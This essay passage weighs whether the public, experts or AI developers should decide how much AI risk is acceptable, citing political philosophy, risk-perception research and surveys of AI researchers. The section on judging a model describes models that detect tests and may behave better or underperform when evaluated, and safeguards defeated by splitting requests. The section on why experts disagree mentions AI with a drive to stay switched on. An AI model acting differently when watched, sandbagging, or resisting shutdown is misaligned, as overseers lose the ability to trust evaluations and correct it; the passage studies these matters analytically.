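In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Orwat, Bareis and colleagues describe such decisions as normative choices and find them throughout the Act. Someone must choose what a right such as privacy or human dignity means for a given system, how to measure a violation, how to combine different violations into one level of risk, and what level is acceptable. It is partly unclear how the Act divides these choices among various actors, including private ones. Orwat and colleagues call for further political processes and scientific debate so that the choices have democratic legitimacy. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also want regulators and the people affected to have a say in judgements about acceptable risk. For shortlisting software, the people affected would include job applicants,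 who could say which errors they most want to avoid but would need engineers to tell them which combinations of errors are possible.

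## Why should the public decide?

Even if the acceptable level of AI risk depends on values, that alone does not show that the public should set it. A judge, a bishop or the head of an AI company might have better values than most voters, so defenders of democratic authority have to explain why the public should decide anyway. Their explanations start from different assumptions, and some would justify much more public involvement than others.

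### Consent

A surgeon does nothing wrong by performing an operation with a 1% chance of killing a patient who understands the danger and agrees to it, but performing it on an unwilling stranger would be a crime, however skilled the surgeon. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund argues that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise. A contributor to Liberty Matters (2016), an online forum on political thought, applies a similar idea to lawmaking. People who knowingly choose a risky procedure may have to accept a bad result, but this is much less clear for people who never had the chance to refuse.

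A developer that releases a powerful AI model exposes most people to risk without asking for their agreement. Someone who has never used the model could still die in an attack that it made possible.

Taken literally, though, a right to refuse would let one person stop anything. If 99.99% of the 340 million people in the United States agreed to a release, 34,000 would still object. The same right would forbid driving. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder starts from the plausible idea that a right not to be harmed implies a right not to be put at risk. Steigleder finds that such a right, if unqualified, would have "entirely implausible consequences", because almost everything we do endangers somebody slightly.

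Sune Holm examines two replies to the objection in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016). One is that only risks above a certain size violate rights. The other is that violations are permissible but must all be compensated. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the objection looks fatal unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies. For AI, setting that threshold means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is the decision that consent was supposed to help with. Compensation can't help people who have been killed, and a company that had contributed to a catastrophe might not have the money to pay the survivors.

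Most defenders of democracy therefore require only that each person have an equal say in the decision, not that each person consent to the risk. This protects individuals less, because a person who loses the vote still faces a danger she refused. It also needs a different justification. Estlund points out that most people never consented to their own state's authority, so consent cannot explain why a majority may bind them.

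In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024), Wielinga and Buijsman argue that developers who decide alone fail to treat the people affected as equals, and that this would be wrong even if the public would have chosen no better. They draw partly on experiments about what people regard as fair, including a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may simply have discovered that the division was already the best available. The study also doesn't show that people were treated fairly, because it measured only whether they felt they were.

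Giving a country's voters an equal say would still exclude most of the people at risk. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single country can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because the weapons would also affect foreigners who cannot vote there. An American referendum on an AI model would likewise exclude about 96% of the world's population, along with everyone not yet born. Because today's voters would enjoy the early benefits of AI but bear only part of a permanent loss, they might also accept too much risk on behalf of later generations.

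This is a good reason to doubt that any one country can consent for the world, but it is a weak argument for leaving the decision to a company, whose board represents far fewer of the people at risk. If anything, it supports using treaties and international bodies, though these are harder to build and further from the individual voter.

### Dahl's case against guardianship

The oldest rival to democracy is rule by an elite with superior knowledge and a sincere commitment to the common good, whom Plato called guardians. The political scientist Robert Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, tested this idea on nuclear weapons policy. That policy seemed to suit the idea best because few subjects were as complicated and none had such large consequences.

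Dahl argued that guardians would need moral understanding as well as technical knowledge. Nuclear strategists, for example, had to judge whether a country may threaten a war it would be wrong to fight, what it may target, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. He saw no reason to think the small circle of officials who made American nuclear policy was especially good at answering such questions. They were trained in other subjects, and he suspected that their training might even dull their moral sense.

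He also used an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Each saves 200 people on average, so expected deaths cannot settle the choice. Most people pick the certain programme, but they switch to the gamble when researchers word the same options differently, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

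Dahl thought that nuclear strategy involved the same kind of choice on a larger scale. Suppose one strategy carries a 5% chance of a war that kills everyone in the country, and another a 20% chance of a war that kills a quarter of them. Expected deaths are 5% of the population either way. Experts can try to estimate the probabilities, but Dahl denied that their expertise could determine which gamble a country should take. AI policy could pose a similar choice, for example between many developers whose failures would be modest and one heavily guarded project whose failure would be much worse.

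Dahl accepted that experts know things the public does not, but he thought their judgements also rest on untested assumptions about how the world works. For example, American planners decided to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile. Critics, relying largely on common sense, warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply. These cases show that experts make bad mistakes, but Dahl gave no evidence that a referendum would have avoided them.

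Besides knowledge, guardians would need to put the public's interests before their own. Dahl cited Lord Acton's warning that power corrupts, and John Stuart Mill's view that people's interests are safe only when they can defend those interests themselves. In *On Democracy* (1998), he added that somebody must choose the first guardians and remove the bad ones. If the guardians choose their own successors, rule by the talented may turn into rule by a few families.

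Some critics think Dahl underrated differences in ability. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects his arguments, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. Dahl could grant this, even if the differences in skill are large, because he concluded only that no group of adults is so clearly better qualified that it should hold complete and final authority over the government.

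A more serious difficulty in applying Dahl to AI is that few technocrats want what he called guardians, rulers to whom the public has given up authority for good and from whom it could recover that authority only by revolution. Dahl distinguished this from delegated authority, which the public can take back, and repeated the adage that experts belong "on tap, not on top". An AI safety agency that Congress had created and could abolish would exercise delegated authority, which Dahl's argument allows. His argument therefore counts against giving experts the last word on acceptable risk, but offers little guidance on how many decisions the public should delegate to them.

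AI developers do not fit neatly into either of Dahl's categories. The public never delegated the decision about acceptable risk to them, but a legislature could take it away. That power is less useful if legislators cannot tell from a system card when they need to use it. They may also act too late, since they cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Being right and being in charge

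Estlund concedes more to the technocrat than Dahl does. He accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others. But he denies that their knowledge entitles them to rule. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

Estlund argues that a claim to authority needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. Objections from people who are vicious or just want to dominate others do not count, but many mistaken objections do. He suggests that even if the pope knew God's will, that would not justify a state in forcing atheists to obey Catholic doctrine, because an atheist's doubts are reasonable even if they are wrong.

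Even if one group of AI researchers knows how much risk to accept, a citizen could reasonably doubt that it does, because other researchers with equally good credentials give very different estimates of the danger. Daniel Viehoff similarly argues in *Authority and Expertise* that obeying an expert helps only if it is easier to do reliably than judging the matter oneself. He adds that in a divided society, citizens often have no good reason to follow experts, or have good reason to follow different ones, so no expert gains authority over everybody.

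In an exchange on the website Cato Unbound, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that a majority bosses people too. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (2006), and added that he had nothing against legitimate bosses. He claimed only that knowing best is not enough to make someone a legitimate boss. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" sounds much more satisfactory than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test was close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

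The charge of circularity has some force, since much depends on which doubts count as reasonable. The philosopher Jason Brennan raises a different objection. As Caplan reports in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan would bar uninformed and irrational people from voting. This kind of argument does not need to show that experts deserve power, because it rests on the claim that incompetent people should not have power over others.

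Estlund thinks the authority of a vote depends partly on whether the procedure tends to reach good decisions. If only fairness mattered, a government could toss a coin, which treats everyone equally because no one can affect the result, and which costs much less than an election. People reject the coin because they expect a decision to reflect some thought. Estlund compares democracy with a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong. The verdict has this force partly because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, tend to get the answer right. By the same reasoning, a hurried poll on whether an AI model is too dangerous would have little authority. A public body would have more if it first heard evidence from the developers and their critics, so experts would have an essential role as witnesses.

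### The developer's conflict of interest

The companies that judge whether a model is safe enough also profit from its release, so they may accept more risk than they would if they bore all the consequences. This argument for letting the public decide does not depend on a theory of political authority.

The previous section's rule, which allows release only if the probability of danger is below B/(B + H), shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a safe model would bring the world $50 billion in benefits, $10 billion of which goes to the developer, and a dangerous one would do $5 trillion of harm. For the world, the limit is 50/5,050, or about 1%. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so if the developer is worth $200 billion, its own limit is 10/210, or about 4.8%. If the probability of danger is between these limits, releasing the model will, on average, benefit the company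 and leave the world worse off.

The bias depends on how the company's share of the benefit compares with its share of the harm. Here the company collects 20% of the benefit and bears 4% of the harm. If it collected only 2% of the benefit and still bore 4% of the harm, it would be too cautious. Fear of scandal or lawsuits can also hold a company back, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that developers do sometimes give up revenue. Still, outsiders cannot easily check whether a given decision is too risky or too cautious. Khlaaf and West complain that developers' own assessments escape independent scrutiny, and that in military uses government classification adds to the companies' own secrecy.

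Developers can also present their private interest as a public service. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann, writing for Publix, a Berlin journalism centre, observes that many people think it is acceptable for companies to decide alone when to deploy new AI tools, because only they have the know-how and speed to beat undemocratic rivals. Know-how may qualify a company to build a model, but the company still has a stake in whether to release it.

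A technocrat can accept all of this and propose independent experts instead. Scientists on public salaries, with no shares in AI companies and no prospect of a job at one, would not have the developer's conflict of interest. The public also has interests of its own. Voters in a country that hosts a leading AI company may enjoy the jobs and tax revenue while much of the danger falls abroad.

Experts who are independent of industry may still not be detached. The mathematician John Kemeny chaired the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a passage Dahl quotes, Kemeny recalled distinguished scientists whose beliefs bordered on religion, and who overstated what they knew because they had become advocates. Someone also has to appoint independent experts. *From technology to democracy* finds that none of the expert-driven mechanisms it examines under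 the EU's AI Act (harmonised standards, voluntary codes and supervised trials) is inherently democratic. Their legitimacy depends on how far other people can take part and hold the experts to account.

Developers' conflict of interest is a strong reason to take the final decision away from them, and perhaps the easiest one for people with different politics to accept. But it gives no reason to prefer a citizens' vote to an independent agency. Supporters of a vote have to rely on Dahl's or Estlund's arguments for that.

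### Did earlier industries leave the decision to the public?

Khlaaf and West object, partly on historical grounds, that AI developers have taken over the setting of risk thresholds. They maintain that broad democratic deliberation produced the limits for earlier dangerous technologies, even during the Cold War, and that AI companies and safety organisations now use the supposed race with China to justify weaker limits.

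Part of Khlaaf and West's evidence is how developers use the term "safety case". In established engineering practice, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a target somebody has already set. Google DeepMind's framework instead described using a safety case to set the target itself. Khlaaf and West object that setting a target and arguing that a model meets it ought to be separate jobs. A company that does both at once can choose a target that its model will meet.

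They also contrast vague promises that, for example, a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" with the numerical scales engineers use in other fields. At the strictest of the four safety integrity levels, a protective system may fail at most 0.01% of the times it has to act. AI developers set no comparable numerical limit for their models.

The evidence that such limits were once set democratically is weaker. Khlaaf and West rely heavily on Chauncey Starr's opinion about the proper role of technologists, and on one study of nuclear policy in the United States and South Korea. Their example of a nuclear limit is Starr's recommendation of at most about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he derived from the everyday risks that people already accept. Starr was a technologist who had worked to commercialise nuclear power, so his proposing the number fits poorly with the claim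 that technologists used to leave such numbers to others. The safety integrity levels also come from an international engineering standard, not from a legislature.

The wider history is mixed too. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Its successor as regulator published numerical safety goals in 1983, decades after the first commercial reactors began operating. The FAA's limit on catastrophic aircraft failures appears in technical guidance, and few passengers have heard of it. Dahl described a small group of officials making the decisions about nuclear weapons.

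A narrower version of the claim is true. Engineers often proposed the limits in aviation and nuclear power, but a public agency adopted them under laws that elected representatives had passed and could change. A manufacturer could not rewrite a limit on its own a week before launch, as Anthropic did with one of its security requirements. AI developers are mostly not subject to this kind of outside authority, and that difference remains even if the earlier decisions were not especially democratic.

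"Taken over" also overstates what the developers did. Governments had set no limit on AI risk for companies to take over, and at the Seoul summit companies promised to define intolerable risk for themselves with governments' approval. Khlaaf and West acknowledge that agreeing on society's tolerance for a technology can take years or decades. Companies will keep releasing models in the meantime, and the proposal to wait for democratic deliberation does not specify what limit should apply until the deliberation ends.

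### Values already in law

In *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, John P. Nelson proposes shortening the wait by starting from decisions that democracies have already made. He criticises lists of AI ethics principles for reaching agreement only on uncontroversial terms. For example, people agree that AI should be fair but disagree about what fairness requires.

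Nelson would build instead on "public values", a term from the policy scholar Barry Bozeman for the goals that almost everyone in a political community endorses, even when they disagree about how to reach them. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90% supported principles including physical safety, freedom of speech and equal access to civil rights, and over 80% supported privacy and access to health care. Nelson finds the same values in constitutions, court decisions and the laws behind agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, which grew out of public anger at fake medicines and adulterated food. Congress applied them to AI in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which bans sharing sexually explicit images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated images.

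This approach is more stable than asking the public about each new model, because opinions about an unfamiliar technology can change quickly as people learn about it, while the values behind them tend to last. A regulator could ask whether a model threatens public safety or civil liberties without first holding a vote on whether those things matter.

But shared values do not determine how much risk is acceptable. Two people who both value physical safety can disagree about whether a new cancer treatment is worth a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. Nelson acknowledges that values such as liberty and equality conflict, and that people dispute what shared values mean in particular cases. He expects politics to settle these disputes through trial and error, with states trying different rules and citizens deliberating about them. Trial and error works for harms that a legislature can observe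 and correct, such as the spread of fake images, but it works much less well for catastrophes, because the first error may cause the catastrophe that the rules were meant to prevent.

### Himmelreich's case against more participation

If elected institutions already express the public's values, what would further participation add? In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich argues that having more people take part more directly in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment, would often add little and could do harm.

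One of Himmelreich's objections to public participation in AI concerns legitimacy. Participation takes money and time and may produce worse decisions, so it needs to be justified. According to *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), Himmelreich thinks it could be justified where power is coercive or has pervasive effects, or where people are bound together in a cooperative system. He argues that AI itself does not meet these conditions. A court that uses an algorithm, for example, was already coercive before it bought the software, and citizens already have rights against the court.

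Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts all rely on it. They admit that this stretches the ordinary meaning of coercion. The dangers that concern frontier developers allow a simpler reply, because a model that helps someone start an epidemic affects people whether or not any institution they deal with uses AI. Himmelreich's objection is therefore stronger against public workshops on a city's parking algorithm than against a public say in whether to release such a model.

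He also considers new forms of participation redundant because they overlap with existing governance. A parliament that can legislate on AI already has a better claim to speak for the public than a panel of volunteers. *Power to the People?* (Birhane et al., 2022) is much more sympathetic to participation but agrees on this point, saying that exercises run by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics". If a frontier developer invited a thousand users to vote on its risk threshold, the company would still choose the participants, the question and what to do with the answer.

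Himmelreich worries that participation can be unjust because it uses up resources and the burden can fall on the wrong people. Unpaid evening meetings suit people with free time and confidence, so their preferences may count for more than those of a nurse on a night shift. Communities that a technology has already harmed may have to explain the damage repeatedly to the institutions responsible for it. Himmelreich doubts that participation is the right remedy for such injustices.

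Recent work on public agencies supports some of this pessimism. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that agencies have become very good at documenting what communities say about AI without letting it limit what the agencies do. On this account, part of the problem is that officials turn objections into records that fit their procedures, and an objection to having the system at all may not fit those procedures.

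*The urban right to AI* (2026), which defends participation in decisions about AI in public spaces, answers the objection that participation is expensive by comparing the expense with the cost of a harmful or illegitimate system. Cities already pay for consultation on roads and buildings, and could spend more where an AI system poses more risk. Residents would have power over the system's objectives and acceptable risks, and experts would set technical parameters within those limits. The reply about expense is reasonable, but the danger that organised interests will capture the process is harder to answer, and clear rules and training for participants only partly reduce it.

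Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, so he is not defending rule by experts. He says the question is less whether to democratise AI than how. Someone could accept all his objections and still hold that a legislature should decide how much AI risk is acceptable, or should oversee an agency that must publish and defend its limit. But no US agency yet has the power to set such a limit, so reformers who follow Himmelreich would first have to persuade Congress to create that power.

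## Why should experts decide?

Technocrats argue that experts should make the whole decision about whether an AI model goes on sale, because it depends on knowledge that is very hard to acquire and to pass on. Even a citizen who knows exactly how she weighs lives against benefits cannot make that decision without knowing how likely the model is to do harm and how far to trust the tests behind that estimate.

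### What it takes to judge a model

A test score shows the least that a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of how the field assesses and controls danger, warns that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse software tools than later users will. Suppose a model completes one step of a cyberattack in 10% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who tries 30 times has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The review also warns that small changes in the wording of a question or the set-up of a test can change the result. Someone who reads in a system card that a model fell below a threshold therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried to get the model to show everything it can do, which is called elicitation, and whether a determined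 attacker would try harder.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, much as learners drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. Test questions often look artificial, and a model that recognises them might avoid dangerous behaviour that it would show with real users, or give weaker answers than it could. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognising a test does not prove that a model acts differently in one, but it makes good behaviour harder to interpret, because a safe model and a model that has spotted the test could produce the same transcript. Researchers can build more realistic tests or look for signs of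 recognition in the model's internal activity, and both take specialist skill.

The remaining question is whether the safeguards hold. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that screen questions and answers, and suspend suspicious accounts. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, one request in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same trick, such as splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, defeats all three, as many as 100 in 1,000 get past. In older industries, engineers know the limits of a protective device from long experience. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI safeguards are recent and that some have no sustained record in real use, so nobody can state their reliability with the same confidence.

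Jeffrey wanted experts to report only probabilities, but a technocrat can reply that AI experts often have none. They have test results, doubts about the tests and a rough picture of the attackers. Deciding how much doubt to tolerate requires knowing which doubts are serious. A citizen who hears that testers "may not have elicited the model's full abilities" can't tell whether this is a routine caveat or a reason to stop the release. Testers also replace their tests as models become too capable for them, so a limit that voters set as a score on one test would soon mean something different.

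I think this is the technocrats' best argument, though it is stronger against some limits than others. Voters could hardly keep a limit up to date if it were written in test scores. A limit written as a frequency of disasters, like the FAA's, would still mean the same thing when the tests changed, and experts would have to show that a model met it.

### Urgent decisions and secret evidence

Claude Mythos 5 was on the market by June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 by November. A legislature or a citizens' assembly would have struggled to examine Mythos 5 before Mythos 5.2 replaced it. Officials can move faster. The US government imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 on 12 June and lifted them 18 days later, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute had just asked a panel of experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European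 Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030.

The need to decide quickly is a reason to let someone other than the whole public make each release decision. But the public can still set a limit in advance, just as parliaments set speed limits without judging each driver. The case for expert authority is stronger when a new model poses a danger that nobody foresaw when the limit was set.

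Some evidence is also too dangerous to publish. A transcript of a model solving a difficult step in making a pathogen contains the solution. If testers find a prompt that defeats a safeguard, anyone who reads it can use it until the developer fixes the fault. Ziosi and colleagues note that realistic tests can themselves create security risks in areas that touch on national security. A fully public debate about models like these would have to leave out some of the most important facts.

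The need to keep dangerous findings secret is a reason to let only a few people decide, but those people need not be experts. Members of legislatures' intelligence committees read classified material without being intelligence professionals, and courts sometimes hear evidence in closed session. A small group of elected representatives could review the dangerous findings with technical staff to explain them.

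### Breyer and Sunstein on public error

The technocrat's argument so far is that the public lacks knowledge. A harsher argument is that public opinion pushes governments into decisions that cause deaths. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, made this argument about health and environmental regulation in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993).

One of his examples came from a case he had heard himself, about a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was already mostly clean, and one company was fighting an order to spend about $9.3 million on removing the last of the waste. The site was a swamp, so no children were eating soil there. Even if they had been, small children could have eaten some of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm, and the extra cleanup would have raised that to 245 days.

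Breyer thought such waste came from a vicious circle. The public becomes alarmed about a hazard, Congress passes strict and detailed laws, and regulators facing uncertain science choose cautious assumptions. The results look arbitrary, public trust falls, and the next alarm starts the process again. The money could have saved more lives elsewhere. He proposed giving a small, politically insulated group of experienced civil servants the authority to set priorities across agencies.

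The same thing could happen with AI. After a scandal about a chatbot's offensive remarks, a legislature might require months of testing for offensiveness and ignore whether chatbots can help people make biological weapons. Breyer's evidence is open to challenge, however. He relied partly on a table of regulations' costs per death prevented, some of which ran to billions of dollars. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling argued in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998) that some of the costliest rules had never taken effect, and that the figures were so high partly because analysts had discounted lives saved in the future. Breyer also blamed regulators themselves for "tunnel vision", the habit of pursuing one goal until the last bit of progress costs far more than it is worth, which suggests that experts can make that mistake even without public pressure.

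The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that people who feel strongly about a bad outcome attend to how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. He cited an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. To avoid losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10. The shock was 99 times more likely in the second case, but the typical participant would pay less than 50% more to avoid it.

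Someone who reacts much the same way to a 0.01% chance of catastrophe as to a 1% chance cannot apply a release rule based on the probability of danger, whatever limit she favours. Sunstein feared that governments would respond to such reactions by spending heavily on vivid but improbable dangers and neglecting dull ones, and he wanted officials to use cost-benefit analysis as a check. His evidence comes mostly from people answering quickly and alone, so it applies less to citizens who have had time to discuss a question and hear from witnesses.

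### Slovic's defence of lay judgement

Breyer and Sunstein both treat the gap between experts and the public mainly as a gap in knowledge. The psychologist Paul Slovic thought much of it arose because the two groups meant different things by risk. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reported how several groups had ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League's members ranked them twenty-second.

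The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of how many people each activity killed in a year, while lay rankings did not. This was only partly because lay people didn't know the death tolls. When Slovic and his colleagues asked them to estimate deaths in an ordinary year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list. They still ranked it as the riskiest, largely because they could imagine a disastrous year.

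Slovic found that lay judgements of risk varied with two groups of qualities. The first, which he called dread, includes being uncontrollable, being able to kill many people at once, and putting the risks on different people from those who benefit. The second includes being new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. A count of expected deaths omits nearly all of these qualities. An activity that kills 100 people every year and one that kills 10,000 people once a century have the same average death toll, but a society could reasonably object more to the second, because it might wipe out a town. It could also reasonably object more to a danger that a company imposes on strangers than to one that skiers choose.

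If Slovic is right, someone who wants a stricter limit on risk from AI than on risk from skiing is not necessarily confused, because the worst AI risks have most of these qualities. An expert who dismissed her view because the expected death toll was low would be replacing her values with his own.

Slovic's findings give much less support to lay estimates of probability. Dread does not make an accident more likely, and a person who believes that a nuclear power station can explode like an atomic bomb is mistaken, even if her concern about who lives next to it is fair. In *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein argued that ordinary people often disagree with experts because they have the facts wrong. Unfamiliarity is a sensible reason for caution when scientists do not understand a technology either, but a poor one when the technology is new only to the person judging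 it. Slovic's comparison of lay and expert judgments also rests on just 15 experts, who worked in risk assessment and did not necessarily know much about each technology.

### Do AI researchers know how dangerous AI is?

Breyer's and Sunstein's arguments are strongest where experts have reliable figures, such as the number of deaths from X-rays. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers to estimate the risk of catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of its October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research.

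In one question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 who received this wording was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. These results have become a standard point of comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the question, which the audience of a Harvard event answered before the event began. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, and this audience was surveyed more than two years after the researchers.

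Other researchers in the 2023 survey received slightly different wordings, which produced medians of 5% or 10%. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and many of them also saw a substantial chance of disaster.

Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) answers that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, offered payment, did not mention extinction in the invitation and received replies from 15%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. A committed minority is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, although people who declined the survey may differ in ways that nobody measured.

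The accuracy of the answers is more doubtful. Some survey respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two achievements are nearly the same, so a gap of about 70 years suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view. Grace and colleagues describe the respondents as experts in AI research who may lack skill in forecasting, and AI Impacts calls their predictions "inconsistent and unreliable".

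Wording can have an even larger effect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5%. When asked for odds of "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, they gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that a researcher who meant a tiny number could have entered 0% or 1%. The reply is fair, but it would be more reassuring if someone had tested both wordings on AI researchers.

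Different kinds of expert also disagree. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and others in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38%. These estimates cover AI as a whole over many decades, so neither group has estimated the risk of releasing a particular model. But suppose they had given the same figures for a single release. In the earlier example, someone who counted the harm of a dangerous model as 100 times the benefit of a safe one would accept a risk of up to about 1%. She would approve the release on the superforecasters' estimate and refuse it on the AI experts'.

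The 2023 survey is now old, and AI Impacts had not published the results of its 2024 survey by October 2025. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the surveys asked different questions, so the size of any change is uncertain.

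Some of the most prominent warnings come from individuals. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The same week, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Individual estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 1%, given by the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun.

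### Why the experts disagree

Severin Field collected those last two estimates in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (February 2025), in which he tried to explain why the estimates vary. He emailed 1,090 people who worked in machine learning or had published on it, and 111 took part. He asked them how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with statements about AI risk.

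He found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents regarded AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others expected advanced AI to act more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Of the respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

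Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, an expert in building AI can be close to a novice in judging its dangers, much as a good programmer may know little about computer security.

The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Concern about AI may also lead people to read about its dangers, rather than the reverse. When Field gave each respondent a short passage to read, in some cases a warning about AI, their views hardly changed. Only about a tenth of the people he contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to do so. Most of the few safety researchers in the sample came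 from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The safety researchers also knew somewhat less than the other respondents about some standard machine learning methods.

Forecasters disagree about the level of AI risk partly because they disagree about what counts as caused by AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, some forecasters thought AI would be involved in almost every future catastrophe, so they attributed a large share of the total risk to it. Others thought dangers that did not come from AI were also substantial, and gave AI a smaller share. Two people could therefore expect the same wars and epidemics and still report different levels of AI risk.

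### How experts and the public compare

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 119 academic AI experts with those of 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 short scenarios, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

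| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the development is | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| How risky it is for the respondent | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| How useful it is | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| How positive it is overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, but the overall difference was small. Expertise accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the four ratings taken together. The two groups also largely agreed about which scenarios were better or worse, with a correlation of 0.86. Experts saw more risk than the public in some scenarios, such as an AI that "knows everything about me", but much less in self-driving cars.

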